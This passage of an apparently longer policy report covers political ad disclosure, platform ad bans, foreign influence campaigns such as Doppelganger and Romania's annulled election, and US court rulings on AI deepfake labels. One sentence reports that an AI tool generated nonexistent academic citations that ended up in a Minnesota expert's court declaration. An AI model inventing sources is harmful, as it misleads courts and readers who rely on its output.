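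Meta's complaint is easier to understand, because its advertising business depends on using personal data to choose who sees each ad. Most users might have refused a separate request to use their data for politics. But the regulation seems to allow political ads delivered without personal data, so Meta stopped selling political ads to protect its way of selling ads, not because the market had become illegal. SEECheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* noted that a complete ban appeared to go beyond what the regulation required.

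Other critics focused on the bans' drawbacks. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by the ad-tracking group Who Targets Me, expected them to have a large effect on how European politicians campaign online. It also argued that after 2016 people had exaggerated how persuasive Facebook ads were, which is a reason to doubt that banning them would do much for democracy.

### What happened to the ads

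Political advertising fell sharply at first. Political Capital found that most of the biggest political advertisers in Hungary disappeared from the official ad libraries. This was a substantial change because government-aligned groups had dominated online political spending there.

The fact-checking site Lakmusz reported that 14 of the 106 constituency candidates from Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, still ran ads on Facebook in January 2026, three months before the election. Political Capital counted at least 162 of these ads, 122 of them from four candidates. Meta caught only a fraction of the ads.

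These figures probably understate the problem because they cover only one party's candidates in one month and leave out ads from other pages. Even so, they suggest that the ban deterred most of the candidates but that a minority kept getting around it. Rivals who obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage.

Advertisers often got political ads through by presenting them as something else. Political Capital found Hungarian political ads, including deepfakes, in categories such as business and finance. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou, researchers in Cyprus, found election ads still on sale by searching the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of candidates and parties. Such a search misses ads that name no candidate or party, such as an attack on an unnamed "government".

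Campaigns also moved into formats that are harder to monitor. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, described Hungarian campaigners paying influencers for undeclared promotion, boosting the reach of ordinary posts, reviving networks of smear sites and buying existing pages. Nobody seems to have measured how much money moved. Meta's Ad Library gave at least a rough figure for what a party spent on ads there, but influencers have to declare a party's payments themselves, and outsiders may never learn of those they don't declare.

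The loss of targeted ads did not affect all parties equally. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) described how Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, had used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music or Turkish television dramas. Meta's ban ended that targeting weeks before a national election. The party could still post for free but could no longer pay to reach people who did not follow it.

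Researchers also lost records when Google deleted seven years of European political ad history, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025). The EU had just passed a law requiring platforms to keep political ads for seven years. Liberties found that the platforms' general ad archives were hard to search and sometimes lacked the data researchers needed.

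The remaining checks depend heavily on researchers who report ads. The regulation requires the largest platforms to examine reports that an ad breaks the rules and to tell the sender what they did. In the month before an election, they generally have 48 hours to process reports about ads linked to that election. If Political Capital's reports counted as formal notices, Google would therefore seem to have breached the regulation by not answering them in writing.

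### Which AI duties a company can escape by leaving

A company is likely to leave when a disclosure duty applies only to a small line of business that it can close, such as political advertising. Washington's candidates and committees reported paying Facebook about $3.4 million over a decade, a trivial amount for a company of its size.

AI duties vary in how much a company would have to give up to escape them:

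| AI disclosure duty | What a company would have to stop doing |
|---|---|
| Ask political advertisers about AI and label their ads | Selling political ads in that place |
| Record which of its own AI tools a political advertiser used | Offering those tools to political advertisers, or selling political ads |
| Label AI content in ordinary users' posts | Hosting posts in that place |
| Put a machine-readable mark on everything its AI tool makes | Offering the tool in that place |

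Meta and Google already ask political advertisers about AI where they sell political ads, so a law that only required them to ask would be unlikely to drive them out of political advertising. They might leave if a law made them check the answers, publish exact details of every ad and face heavy penalties for mistakes.

When they do leave, the AI question goes too. Liberties found that campaigners in Hungary were promoting AI-generated campaign material on Meta as non-political.

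The EU's political advertising regulation requires notices to include whether AI helped to target or deliver an ad, but not whether AI made it. The European Commission can add items to the notice, so it could in principle add one about AI-generated content. That would help only where someone still sells political ads openly.

Washington's rule comes closer to requiring the record that was missing in the Brink case. Its current version requires ad sellers to disclose any AI technology they provided to make synthetic media for a political ad. If a campaign made a deepfake with Meta's own advertising tools, Meta would have to record it, whatever the campaign told voters. The rule does not cover a video the campaign made elsewhere and uploaded, and Meta can avoid the requirement by not offering its AI tools to political advertisers.

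Duties on ordinary posts and AI tools are harder to escape than duties on political ads, because a company would have to give up far more revenue. Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU but kept Facebook and Instagram running there, and politicians can still post on both. The maker of an AI tool could block requests for political content, which would cost less than leaving the market. That would reduce the AI material that needs a label, but it would also stop campaigns that were willing to label their material from using the tool.

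A disclosure duty on the speaker still applies when a platform stops carrying political ads. A Michigan campaign that publishes an AI-generated ad has to label it wherever it runs, even if Meta and Google refuse to carry it. But the state would then have to find the ad without an ad library, and the campaign might have moved it to an influencer's channel or a smaller site that keeps no archive.

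## Political ads bought from abroad

Michigan can fine a campaign in the state for leaving a notice off an ad, but it has no practical way to fine one run from St Petersburg, Russia. Three cases show how disclosure rules work when the buyer is or may be abroad: Russian ads on Facebook around the 2016 US election, Russian ads in the European Union since 2022, and paid influencers in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Prosecutors, sanctions authorities and a constitutional court all acted, but nobody abroad is known to have paid a penalty for a missing disclosure.

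### Spending bans, disclosure duties and platform duties

A government can ban foreigners from spending money on its elections. It can require disclosure from anyone who campaigns there, wherever they are. It can also put legal duties on the company that carries the ads, if that company has staff, revenue or property within its jurisdiction.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
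| Ban on foreign spending | Foreign nationals may not spend money to influence elections | Foreign groups and individuals who cannot register as campaigners may spend no more than £700 on regulated campaigning | Most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about an election in the three months before it |
| Disclosure duty on the speaker | Disclaimers, reports to the FEC, and registration for people who act in the US on behalf of a foreign principal | Imprints, wherever the promoter is | Sponsor's declaration and label, wherever the sponsor is |
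| Duty on the carrier | No general federal duty on online platforms | Platforms must deal with illegal foreign interference under the Online Safety Act 2023 | The largest platforms must reduce risks to elections and keep ad archives under the Digital Services Act (DSA) |

The American and EU bans on foreign spending both have gaps. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court read the American ban as leaving foreigners free to campaign on issues. The EU ban lets sellers serve any sponsor that declares itself eligible.

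The duties on platforms that carry ads are the easiest to enforce, because platforms have more to lose. The DSA requires online services based outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, whom authorities can hold liable, and the EU's political advertising regulation requires the same of ad sellers. A company that wants to keep its European customers will comply, but a covert Russian agency will not. In the United States, FEC rules forbid anyone to knowingly give substantial assistance to illegal foreign spending, which protects a platform that a buyer has deceived.

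### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that employed hundreds of people to run fake social media accounts. According to the District of Columbia grand jury's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), more than 80 of them were working on the American audience by July 2016.

Accounts linked to the agency bought more than 3,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram from mid-2015 to August 2017 for about $100,000, according to the *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), which Facebook's general counsel gave to a Senate committee. Facebook later identified more, bringing the total to 3,519, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*. Half of the ads cost less than $3, and a quarter never reached anyone. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at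 least one, or less than a cent spent per person. More than half of the views came after the election.

The agency's unpaid posts reached more people. Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have come across at least one over two years, though these posts made up about one in 23,000 items in Americans' news feeds.

American disclaimer rules covered very little of this. They did not apply to unpaid posts, and most of the ads addressed divisive subjects such as immigration and gun rights without asking for a vote. The FEC had also never settled whether Facebook ads needed disclaimers. But the ban on foreign spending clearly covered some ads, including one from May 2016 that told people to vote for Trump.

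The indictment alleges that, to make payments, the agency's staff opened Russian bank accounts and credit cards, often in the names of invented Americans. They also allegedly opened PayPal accounts using real Americans' stolen Social Security numbers and dates of birth, and made fake driver's licenses. They paid for many of the ads in Russian currency, which Stretch called a weak sign of suspicious activity on its own.

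Facebook's 2018 identity check relied on a driver's license and part of a Social Security number. It would have made the agency's work harder, but by 2016 the agency had allegedly learned to obtain both.

Facebook began looking for the ads only after the election, when press reports and members of Congress suggested that Russians had bought some. In September 2017, ten months after the election, it announced what it had found. It removed the accounts because they were fake and coordinated, not because their ads lacked a disclaimer.

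In February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians and three Russian companies. The central charge was conspiracy to obstruct the agencies that administer disclosure of foreign involvement, including the FEC and the Department of Justice. The defendants had not reported their spending or registered as foreign agents. For that charge, prosecutors did not have to prove that any ad was false. Other charges covered fraud and identity theft.

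None of the accused was in custody, and Russia does not extradite its citizens, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported. Only one defendant, a company called Concord Management that was accused of funding the agency, hired American lawyers and answered the charges. In March 2020, shortly before the trial, the Justice Department moved to drop the case against Concord. The department reasoned that the company had "no presence in the United States and no exposure to meaningful punishment", as quoted by Jurecic (2020) in *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*. The government also wanted to avoid revealing its investigative techniques to Russia, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Drops Criminal Case Against Russian Company Accused Of Election Interference*.

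No defendant has stood trial, but the indictment put a detailed account of the operation on the public record and probably keeps the people it names from travelling to countries that might extradite them.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian operation that copies the websites of real newspapers, fills the copies with fake articles and buys Facebook ads to send readers there. The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022. Meta attributed it to two Russian companies and said by the end of 2022 that it had removed 703 pages. The EU sanctioned the companies in July 2023.

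The ads continued after the sanctions. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) analysed leaked files from one of the sanctioned companies, the Social Design Agency. CheckFirst matched cartoons in the files to ads it had already collected, and studied 480 screenshots from Facebook's ad management tool. It estimated that the company's ads had earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU after the sanctions began, which is roughly $42 for each of about 8,000 ads.

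The buyers got around Meta's rules by not declaring that the ads were political. Meta allowed advertisers to run political ads only in the country where they lived, so a Russian buyer who answered honestly could not have reached voters in France or Germany. The buyers also often abandoned a Facebook page after one ad, so they lost little when Meta removed a page.

In *No Embargo In Sight*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) estimated how many undeclared political ads Meta caught. They trained a language model on more than 3,000 ads that they had labelled by hand according to Meta's definition of political advertising, then ran it on the text of 30 million ads launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024.

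The study estimated that advertisers had failed to declare 66 percent of the political ads and that Meta had caught less than 5 percent of those, so about 63 of every 100 political ads ran without a notice. The share of undeclared ads that Meta caught ranged from 3.9 percent in Hungary to 22.8 percent in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study.

These estimates depend on how well the model recognized political ads. Most of the 30 million ads were commercial, so if the model wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, it would add about 30,000 ads that Meta was right to leave alone. Such errors would make advertisers look less honest and Meta less effective than they were. When the researchers labelled ads by hand, they settled borderline cases in Meta's favour, which pushes the estimates in the other direction.

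Two other results suggest that the estimate of Meta's performance is roughly right. Meta caught only 16.3 percent of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Macron, and such ads are among the easiest to recognize. Le Pochat and colleagues, whose audit did not depend on a model, found a similar figure of 4.9 percent worldwide.

Meta did somewhat better against Doppelganger than against undeclared political ads in general, but it still acted on less than 20 percent of the 3,826 ads that Bouchaud and colleagues linked to the operation in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. The 3,826 ads reached 38 million accounts, counting an account once for each ad shown to it. Users saw the ads that Meta caught at least 2.6 million times before it intervened, according to CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks*.

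The operators also moved quickly. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, they were running ads accusing Ukraine's president of embezzling weapons that attackers had used against Israelis. Meta eventually caught 23 percent of the French ads that mentioned Israel, but by then those ads had reached about 386,000 accounts.

AI Forensics published its findings before the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and offered to help Meta detect the network. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* (2024) then found at least 275 more pro-Russian ads that Meta had approved in May 2024. The ads carried no political disclaimer and reached more than three million accounts in Italy, Germany, France and Poland.

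### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who reported no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Investigators said he had received undeclared TikTok endorsements worth more than €1 million, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections*. Romanian intelligence alleged that one TikTok user had paid influencers $381,000 to promote him, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok investigated by European Commission for alleged interference in Romanian election*.

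The Record reported that Georgescu denied knowing about any campaign on his behalf. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round in December 2024. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, which took place in May 2025.

Who paid the influencers is still disputed. When the European Commission opened a case against TikTok, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of serious indications of foreign interference. But some of the public evidence points to payers inside Romania. The TikTok user in the intelligence files, known as BogPR, was Romanian. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party denied intending to help Georgescu.

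None of this rules out Russian involvement, because foreign money can pass through a local payer. Investigators can enforce a ban on foreign spending only if they can trace the money abroad, while a rule that paid posts must name their sponsor applies whether the money is Russian or Romanian.

TikTok's payment records might settle some of these questions, but outsiders have had to guess. In *TikTok este anchetat de Comisia Europeană după documentele trimise de România*, Cojocaru (2026) reported that a television presenter had used the account's user level to estimate BogPR's turnover on TikTok at €1 million.

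The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 17 December 2024. According to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024), the Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to prevent people from manipulating its recommendations, and how the platform handled political ads and paid political content. TikTok says it does not accept paid political ads, but that policy does not prevent a campaign from paying influencers directly.

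Almost two years later, the Commission has not announced a result. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, urged it to publish its findings (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). In October its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was still requesting evidence from TikTok and that the company could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). In November the Commission accused TikTok of breaking the DSA, but over the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations, not the election (Sîrbu, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure"*, 2026).

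The Commission has moved faster on ad archives. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's archive broke the DSA (Lacourt 2025, *European Commission preliminarily findings*). TikTok settled that case in December 2025 by making binding commitments. The same month, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for defects in X's ad archive.

This difference probably reflects what the Commission has to prove. It can test an archive by searching it, but to penalize TikTok over the Romanian election, it has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, and the DSA does not specify what counts as adequate.

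British authorities have done even less against people abroad. The Electoral Commission's fine for missing online imprints went to Reform UK, a domestic party. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, but its first fines were mostly over age checks on pornography sites and unanswered requests for information.

### Do disclosure rules bind only the honest?

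These cases seem to support the claim that disclosure rules bind only people who would have been honest anyway, and the claim is close to true for covert foreign buyers. Neither the Internet Research Agency nor Doppelganger identified itself. Both would have lost their ads if they had, because American law banned the agency's election spending and Meta's residency rule barred Doppelganger's buyers from running political ads in France and Germany.

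The claim is less convincing for domestic campaigners. An American super PAC with an uninformative name may not want voters to know much about it, but it has a treasurer, a bank account and donors who would rather avoid trouble. Professional committees declared nearly all their ads to Facebook. Yet when Facebook banned political ads after the 2020 election, some pages that had always declared their ads appear to have stopped declaring them. Whether people disclose seems to depend more on what they lose by disclosing and whether anyone can punish them than on how honest they are.

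Supporters of disclosure rules can also reply that a missing label gives platforms and police a reason to remove an ad without proving who paid for it or that it is false. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Romanian authorities contacted TikTok about videos that "lacked identifiers", and the company says it acted within 24 hours. In the American case, Facebook first had to establish that the accounts were fake and connected to one another.

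This works best where most advertisers comply. In Le Pochat and colleagues' audit, political pages in the United States declared 99 percent of their ads, so an undeclared ad about a candidate would stand out. AI Forensics estimated that advertisers left two-thirds of political ads undeclared in the 16 EU countries, and at that rate a missing label is weak evidence of deception. Disclosure by honest advertisers can therefore make dishonest ones easier to find, even if covert buyers never disclose.

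But the platform still has to find the undeclared ads. Facebook caught under 4 percent of those from political pages in the United States, where they should have been easiest to spot. Removal is also a weak deterrent when the buyer can open another page the same day, and it can penalize the wrong advertisers. Bouchaud and colleagues judged that 60 percent of the undeclared ads Meta treated as political did not meet Meta's own definition. A buyer with a stolen identity can get past checks for undeclared ads by putting a false name on the ad.

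It is harder for a platform to remove an ad for a missing AI disclosure, because the platform first has to show that the ad was made with AI. A foreign operation can make that more difficult by running an open model in a country whose laws do not require a machine-readable mark.

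## Anonymous speech and compelled labels in the US courts

Some foreign ad buyers hide their names to get around election law, but people who can legally campaign sometimes hide theirs too, because they fear an employer or a neighbour. The US Supreme Court has protected these legal campaigners under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, but it has also upheld "paid for by" notices on ads from organized campaigns.

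AI notices have so far been harder to defend in court than source disclosures, although they should be easier because they don't name anyone. Between August 2025 and September 2026, federal judges ruled against deepfake laws with mandatory labels in California, Hawaii and Montana.

### The right to leave a name off

A Los Angeles ordinance banned handbills that did not carry the names and addresses of the people who wrote, printed and distributed them. Manuel Talley handed out leaflets urging a boycott of shops whose suppliers would not hire minority workers, and a court fined him $10. In *Talley v. California* (1960) the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by six votes to three. The majority noted that persecuted groups could often criticize their rulers only anonymously. The city argued that names helped it trace the people behind fraud and libel, but the ordinance covered all handbills,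 not only fraudulent or libelous ones.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended this protection to election material. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a proposed school tax outside a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which broke an Ohio law requiring the author's name and address. A school official complained months later, after the tax had passed, and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100.

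Ohio argued that requiring names on leaflets helped voters judge them and discouraged lies. The justices disagreed by seven votes to two. They reasoned that the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader adds little to the reader's understanding, and that Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that people lie less when they have to sign their names and that nearly every state had a similar law.

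The McIntyre decision protected someone acting alone with modest means. The majority distinguished her leaflet from the campaign spending reports that the Court had already allowed the government to require, because a spending report reveals less about a person's beliefs than a signed argument does.

### Why "paid for by" survived

The Court had approved those reports in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It applied a test called exacting scrutiny, under which a disclosure rule must have a substantial relation to an important government interest. The justices accepted three interests: telling voters where a candidate's money comes from, deterring corruption, and giving regulators the data to enforce contribution limits. They left an exception for groups that can show a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose their supporters to threats or reprisals.

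*McConnell v. FEC* (2003) upheld the disclosure rules that Congress had added the year before, including the wider disclaimer rules for television and radio. The justices noted that sponsors had hidden behind misleading names. The drug industry had funded a group called Citizens for Better Medicare, and two brothers had paid for ads by Republicans for Clean Air.

The Court's clearest ruling on disclaimers came in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), better known for letting corporations spend unlimited money on election ads. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to run television ads for its film attacking Hillary Clinton. It objected that the required spoken statement of who was responsible for the ad would take four seconds of a ten-second ad. Eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement, reasoning that a disclaimer does not stop anyone from speaking and that voters have an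 interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election, even in an ad for a film.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, citing the treatment of donors who supported Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage. Opponents put the donors' names and addresses on online maps, and some donors lost their jobs or received death threats. Thomas argued that the exception for threatened groups came too late, because a group could usually prove the danger only after its supporters had been harmed.

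These rulings are fairly consistent. Voters learn something from the name of someone who spends enough to buy television time, because that person usually has some influence over the candidate. They would have learned very little from McIntyre's name, and signing the leaflet could have done her considerable harm in a small town.

### A tighter test, and limits on publishers

The Supreme Court made exacting scrutiny stricter in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general a confidential list of their largest donors. The state collected lists from about 60,000 charities a year but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, holding that a disclosure rule must also be narrowly tailored to the interest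 it serves, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

Campaign disclaimer rules have survived the change in at least one important case. In *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block Alaska's requirements to report donors and name them in ads.

A duty on the publisher is harder to defend. After the Russian ads of 2016, Maryland required websites with at least 100,000 monthly American visitors to publish within 48 hours who had bought each political ad and for how much, and to keep further records for state inspectors. The rule covered newspapers as well as social media companies, and *The Washington Post* and *The Baltimore Sun* were among the publishers that sued.

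In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the publishers challenging Maryland's law. The judges objected to the state forcing news organizations to publish material it had chosen and to open their records to inspectors. They also thought the law was poorly suited to its purpose, because it covered only paid ads, while the Russian operation had relied mostly on unpaid posts and social media. Google had already stopped selling political ads in the state. The court held that the law failed even exacting scrutiny, but it limited its ruling to the publishers who had sued.

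The Maryland decision leaves room for rules aimed at the people who buy ads. However, AI laws that require companies that carry ads to keep records could face a similar challenge. Those records would otherwise be the best remedy when advertisers deny using AI.

### A label that names nobody

Suppose McIntyre had illustrated her leaflet with an AI-generated picture of the school superintendent burning money. The superintendent could have learned whom to blame from a source disclosure, but not from a label reading "this image was made with AI."

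An AI label also gives readers information they may be unable to work out for themselves. The Court thought readers could judge McIntyre's arguments without knowing who wrote them. Viewers cannot judge a recording in the same way, because its force depends on whether the event took place. The government therefore seems to have a stronger reason to require an AI label than an author's name, and the speaker a weaker reason to refuse it.

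Opponents answer that the label is still compelled speech. The First Amendment generally protects people from having to express a message written by the government, even a true one. They add that a label might ruin a joke, and that the records needed to check the label might identify the author after all. Judges have considered the first two objections at length, beginning with a case over a video about Kamala Harris.

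### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published a fake Harris campaign ad in July 2024 in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title said the video was a parody. Elon Musk shared it without that title, and his post got more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed several bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day over two of them, AB 2839 and AB 2655.

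In the 120 days before an election, AB 2839 banned knowingly and with malice distributing realistic digital fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment likely to undermine confidence in the result. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label throughout the video, in type at least as large as any other text. Anyone who received an unlabelled fake could sue for damages.

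In October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He accepted that the label would have covered Kohls's entire picture and concluded that such a label would fail even exacting scrutiny. But he wrote that labelling requirements might be constitutional if California made them narrow enough. He left one in force, which requires audio recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

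In August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California went further in his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* and struck down the whole law. California had asked him to judge the satire label by the test for campaign finance disclosures. He refused, holding that the work of humorists was unlike campaign finance, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He held that compelled statements in non-commercial speech require strict scrutiny, under which the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

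Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. The state's evidence included the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and a study of how deepfakes can confuse voters. But he found that the state had not shown why it could not rely on existing remedies such as defamation suits, fact-checking, or a narrower ban on lies about when and where to vote.

He had other objections that a better-designed label would not have cured:

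- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that helped, so it favoured one viewpoint.
- It let almost anyone sue, which invited political opponents to use it against each other.
- Speakers could not predict what would "harm" a candidate's prospects. A fake clip of a candidate promising open borders might please some voters and repel others. At the hearing, California's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

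Mendez also struck down the audio notice he had previously left in place, because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. The satire label would have failed even without its type-size rule, because the state would then have required labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes.

The argument that a label spoils the joke is weaker than the ruling suggests, because Kohls had already put the word "parody" in his title. The serious problem was the type size California required. A small notice at the end of a video would interfere much less with satire, though it might do little for viewers who stop watching early.

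Mendez's broader reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*, which applied exacting scrutiny to compelled words in political ads. He distinguished the case because satirists are not campaigners. If higher courts accept that distinction, they could uphold AI labels on paid campaign ads but reject them on comedy. If they instead hold that any compelled statement outside commercial speech triggers strict scrutiny, most state AI notices are at risk.

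A state that requires only a modest notice would have a better case than California did. Michigan's video notice applies only to paid ads, can be smaller than California's label and has to stay on screen for only four seconds, as long as Citizens United had to show its disclaimer. Michigan's required wording is harder to defend because it can overstate how much of an ad is AI-generated.

### Labels that platforms must add

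AB 2655 made platforms with at least a million users in California responsible for dealing with deceptive fakes. A brief by X Corp. (2026), which runs the social network X and was one of the plaintiffs, describes how the law worked. When a user reported a fake, the platform had 36 hours to reply and, if the law applied, 72 hours to remove or label it. The removal rules applied close to an election, and the labelling rules applied for a longer period. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could sue.

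They could sue a platform for leaving up a fake, but nobody could use the law to sue it for removing a genuine video. X, which had an interest in making the law look unworkable, argued that this would push platforms to delete too much, and the incentive it described is real. Platforms would also have had to know what each candidate had said, and the district court counted at least 866 candidates and local election officials the law would protect in the 2026 cycle.

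In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms, overrode all of AB 2655. Judge Mendez did not rule on the free speech arguments. According to Courthouse News, the ruling protects only X and Rumble, a video platform.

California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the lawyers who represent Kohls, lists the state's opening brief in January 2026 and the plaintiffs' answer in March. In their answer, the plaintiffs defend the Section 230 ruling and ask the Ninth Circuit to consider the First Amendment as well. If the judges rule on Section 230 alone, they will settle little about labels that speakers add themselves.

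### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

From February of each election year until the general election, Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime for nearly anyone to recklessly distribute a realistic fake that risked harming a candidate or changing votes. A label was a defence, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in type as large as the largest other text. A person who altered an existing picture also had to cite the original.

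The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also joined the California case, challenged the law with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with messages such as "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would rather stay silent than add a disclaimer.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Hawaii argued that its restrictions did not threaten satire because no reasonable viewer would believe it. But people had mistaken the Bee's articles for news, and fact-checkers had examined them. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the plaintiffs had good reason to fear prosecution, especially as the state would not rule out prosecuting them. She ruled for them on 30 January 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to resume.

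Park's reasons largely matched Mendez's, but Hawaii's law was broader in some respects. The state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person. It covered anything made with "digital technology", an undefined term that might include minor photo editing. It also punished people for creating a risk of harm, even if no harm followed.

Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would help. Hawaii's expert objected that it would take more resources than a ban, and Park held that a state may not restrict speech to save effort. That is a sound answer to Hawaii's argument, but it does not show that a literacy campaign would work in the weeks before a vote, and Park did not require the plaintiffs to prove that it would.

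Montana's law applied in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent mailers with altered pictures that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Drew reported in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* that two of the lawmakers shown were running in Republican primaries and said the mailers broke the law.

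Bartel and the political action committee Accountability in State Government sued in May 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* describes their objections to the law's restrictions and its "government-drafted disclaimers". In September Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

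The Montana case is a worse sign for AI labels than those in California and Hawaii. Its plaintiffs were sending campaign mail to voters, so states cannot assume that judges will object to these laws only when comedians sue. Still, all three states are in the Ninth Circuit, and trial judges' rulings there do not bind courts in Michigan or most other states with AI notice laws.

Minnesota has had more success defending its law so far. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in order to influence an election, and it has no exception for labelled content. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law while the case went on. She found that Kohls had no standing to sue because his labelled parodies were outside the law, and that Franson had waited too long to ask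 for urgent relief.

Provinzino did not decide whether the law was constitutional. She also threw out a declaration by Jeff Hancock of Stanford, one of Minnesota's experts on misinformation, because it cited nonexistent academic articles that an AI tool had generated. X filed its own suit against the law in April 2025.

The courts found that Kohls was at risk from California's law but not from Minnesota's, even though both laws covered only realistic fakes. Satirists would find it hard to tell from the two rulings when a joke is convincing enough to need a label.

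### Why California's rule for committees survived

AB 2355, another AI bill Newsom signed in September 2024, requires political committees to state on an ad if they used AI to generate or substantially alter it. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that Mendez left the disclosure requirement for candidates and committees in place when he blocked AB 2839. Kohls had not challenged the requirement, so Mendez did not have to rule on it.

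Several features of the law would help it if someone did sue. It applies to organizations that already register, report their spending and put their names on ads. It requires a notice but bans nothing, and the same rule covers ads no matter whom they help or hurt. The state's campaign finance regulator enforces it, so an offended viewer cannot sue for damages. A court could plausibly treat it as another campaign disclaimer and apply exacting scrutiny.

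The committee rule covers less speech. In California, an individual who independently spends $1,000 or more on a race in a year counts as a committee. But Kohls's video cost him little to distribute and reached a huge audience through someone else's account, so the rule would probably not have covered it.

| Law | Who had to label | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Mainly satirists and candidates who faked themselves; most other harmful fakes were illegal | Struck down in August 2025 |
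| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Blocked for X and Rumble in August 2025; California appealed |
| California AB 2355 | Political committees | Not part of the Kohls case |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Nearly anyone who spread a realistic fake | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana's 2025 law | People who spread deceptive fakes within 60 days of an election | Judge ruled for the challengers in September 2026 |
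| Minnesota's deepfake law | Nobody, as a label was no defence | Judge refused to block it in January 2025 |

A federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to describe their training data, and xAI, Musk's AI company, appealed. The state argues that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Courts usually protect speech about commercial products less strongly than political speech, so the case offers limited guidance on campaign ads.

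### When the record identifies the author

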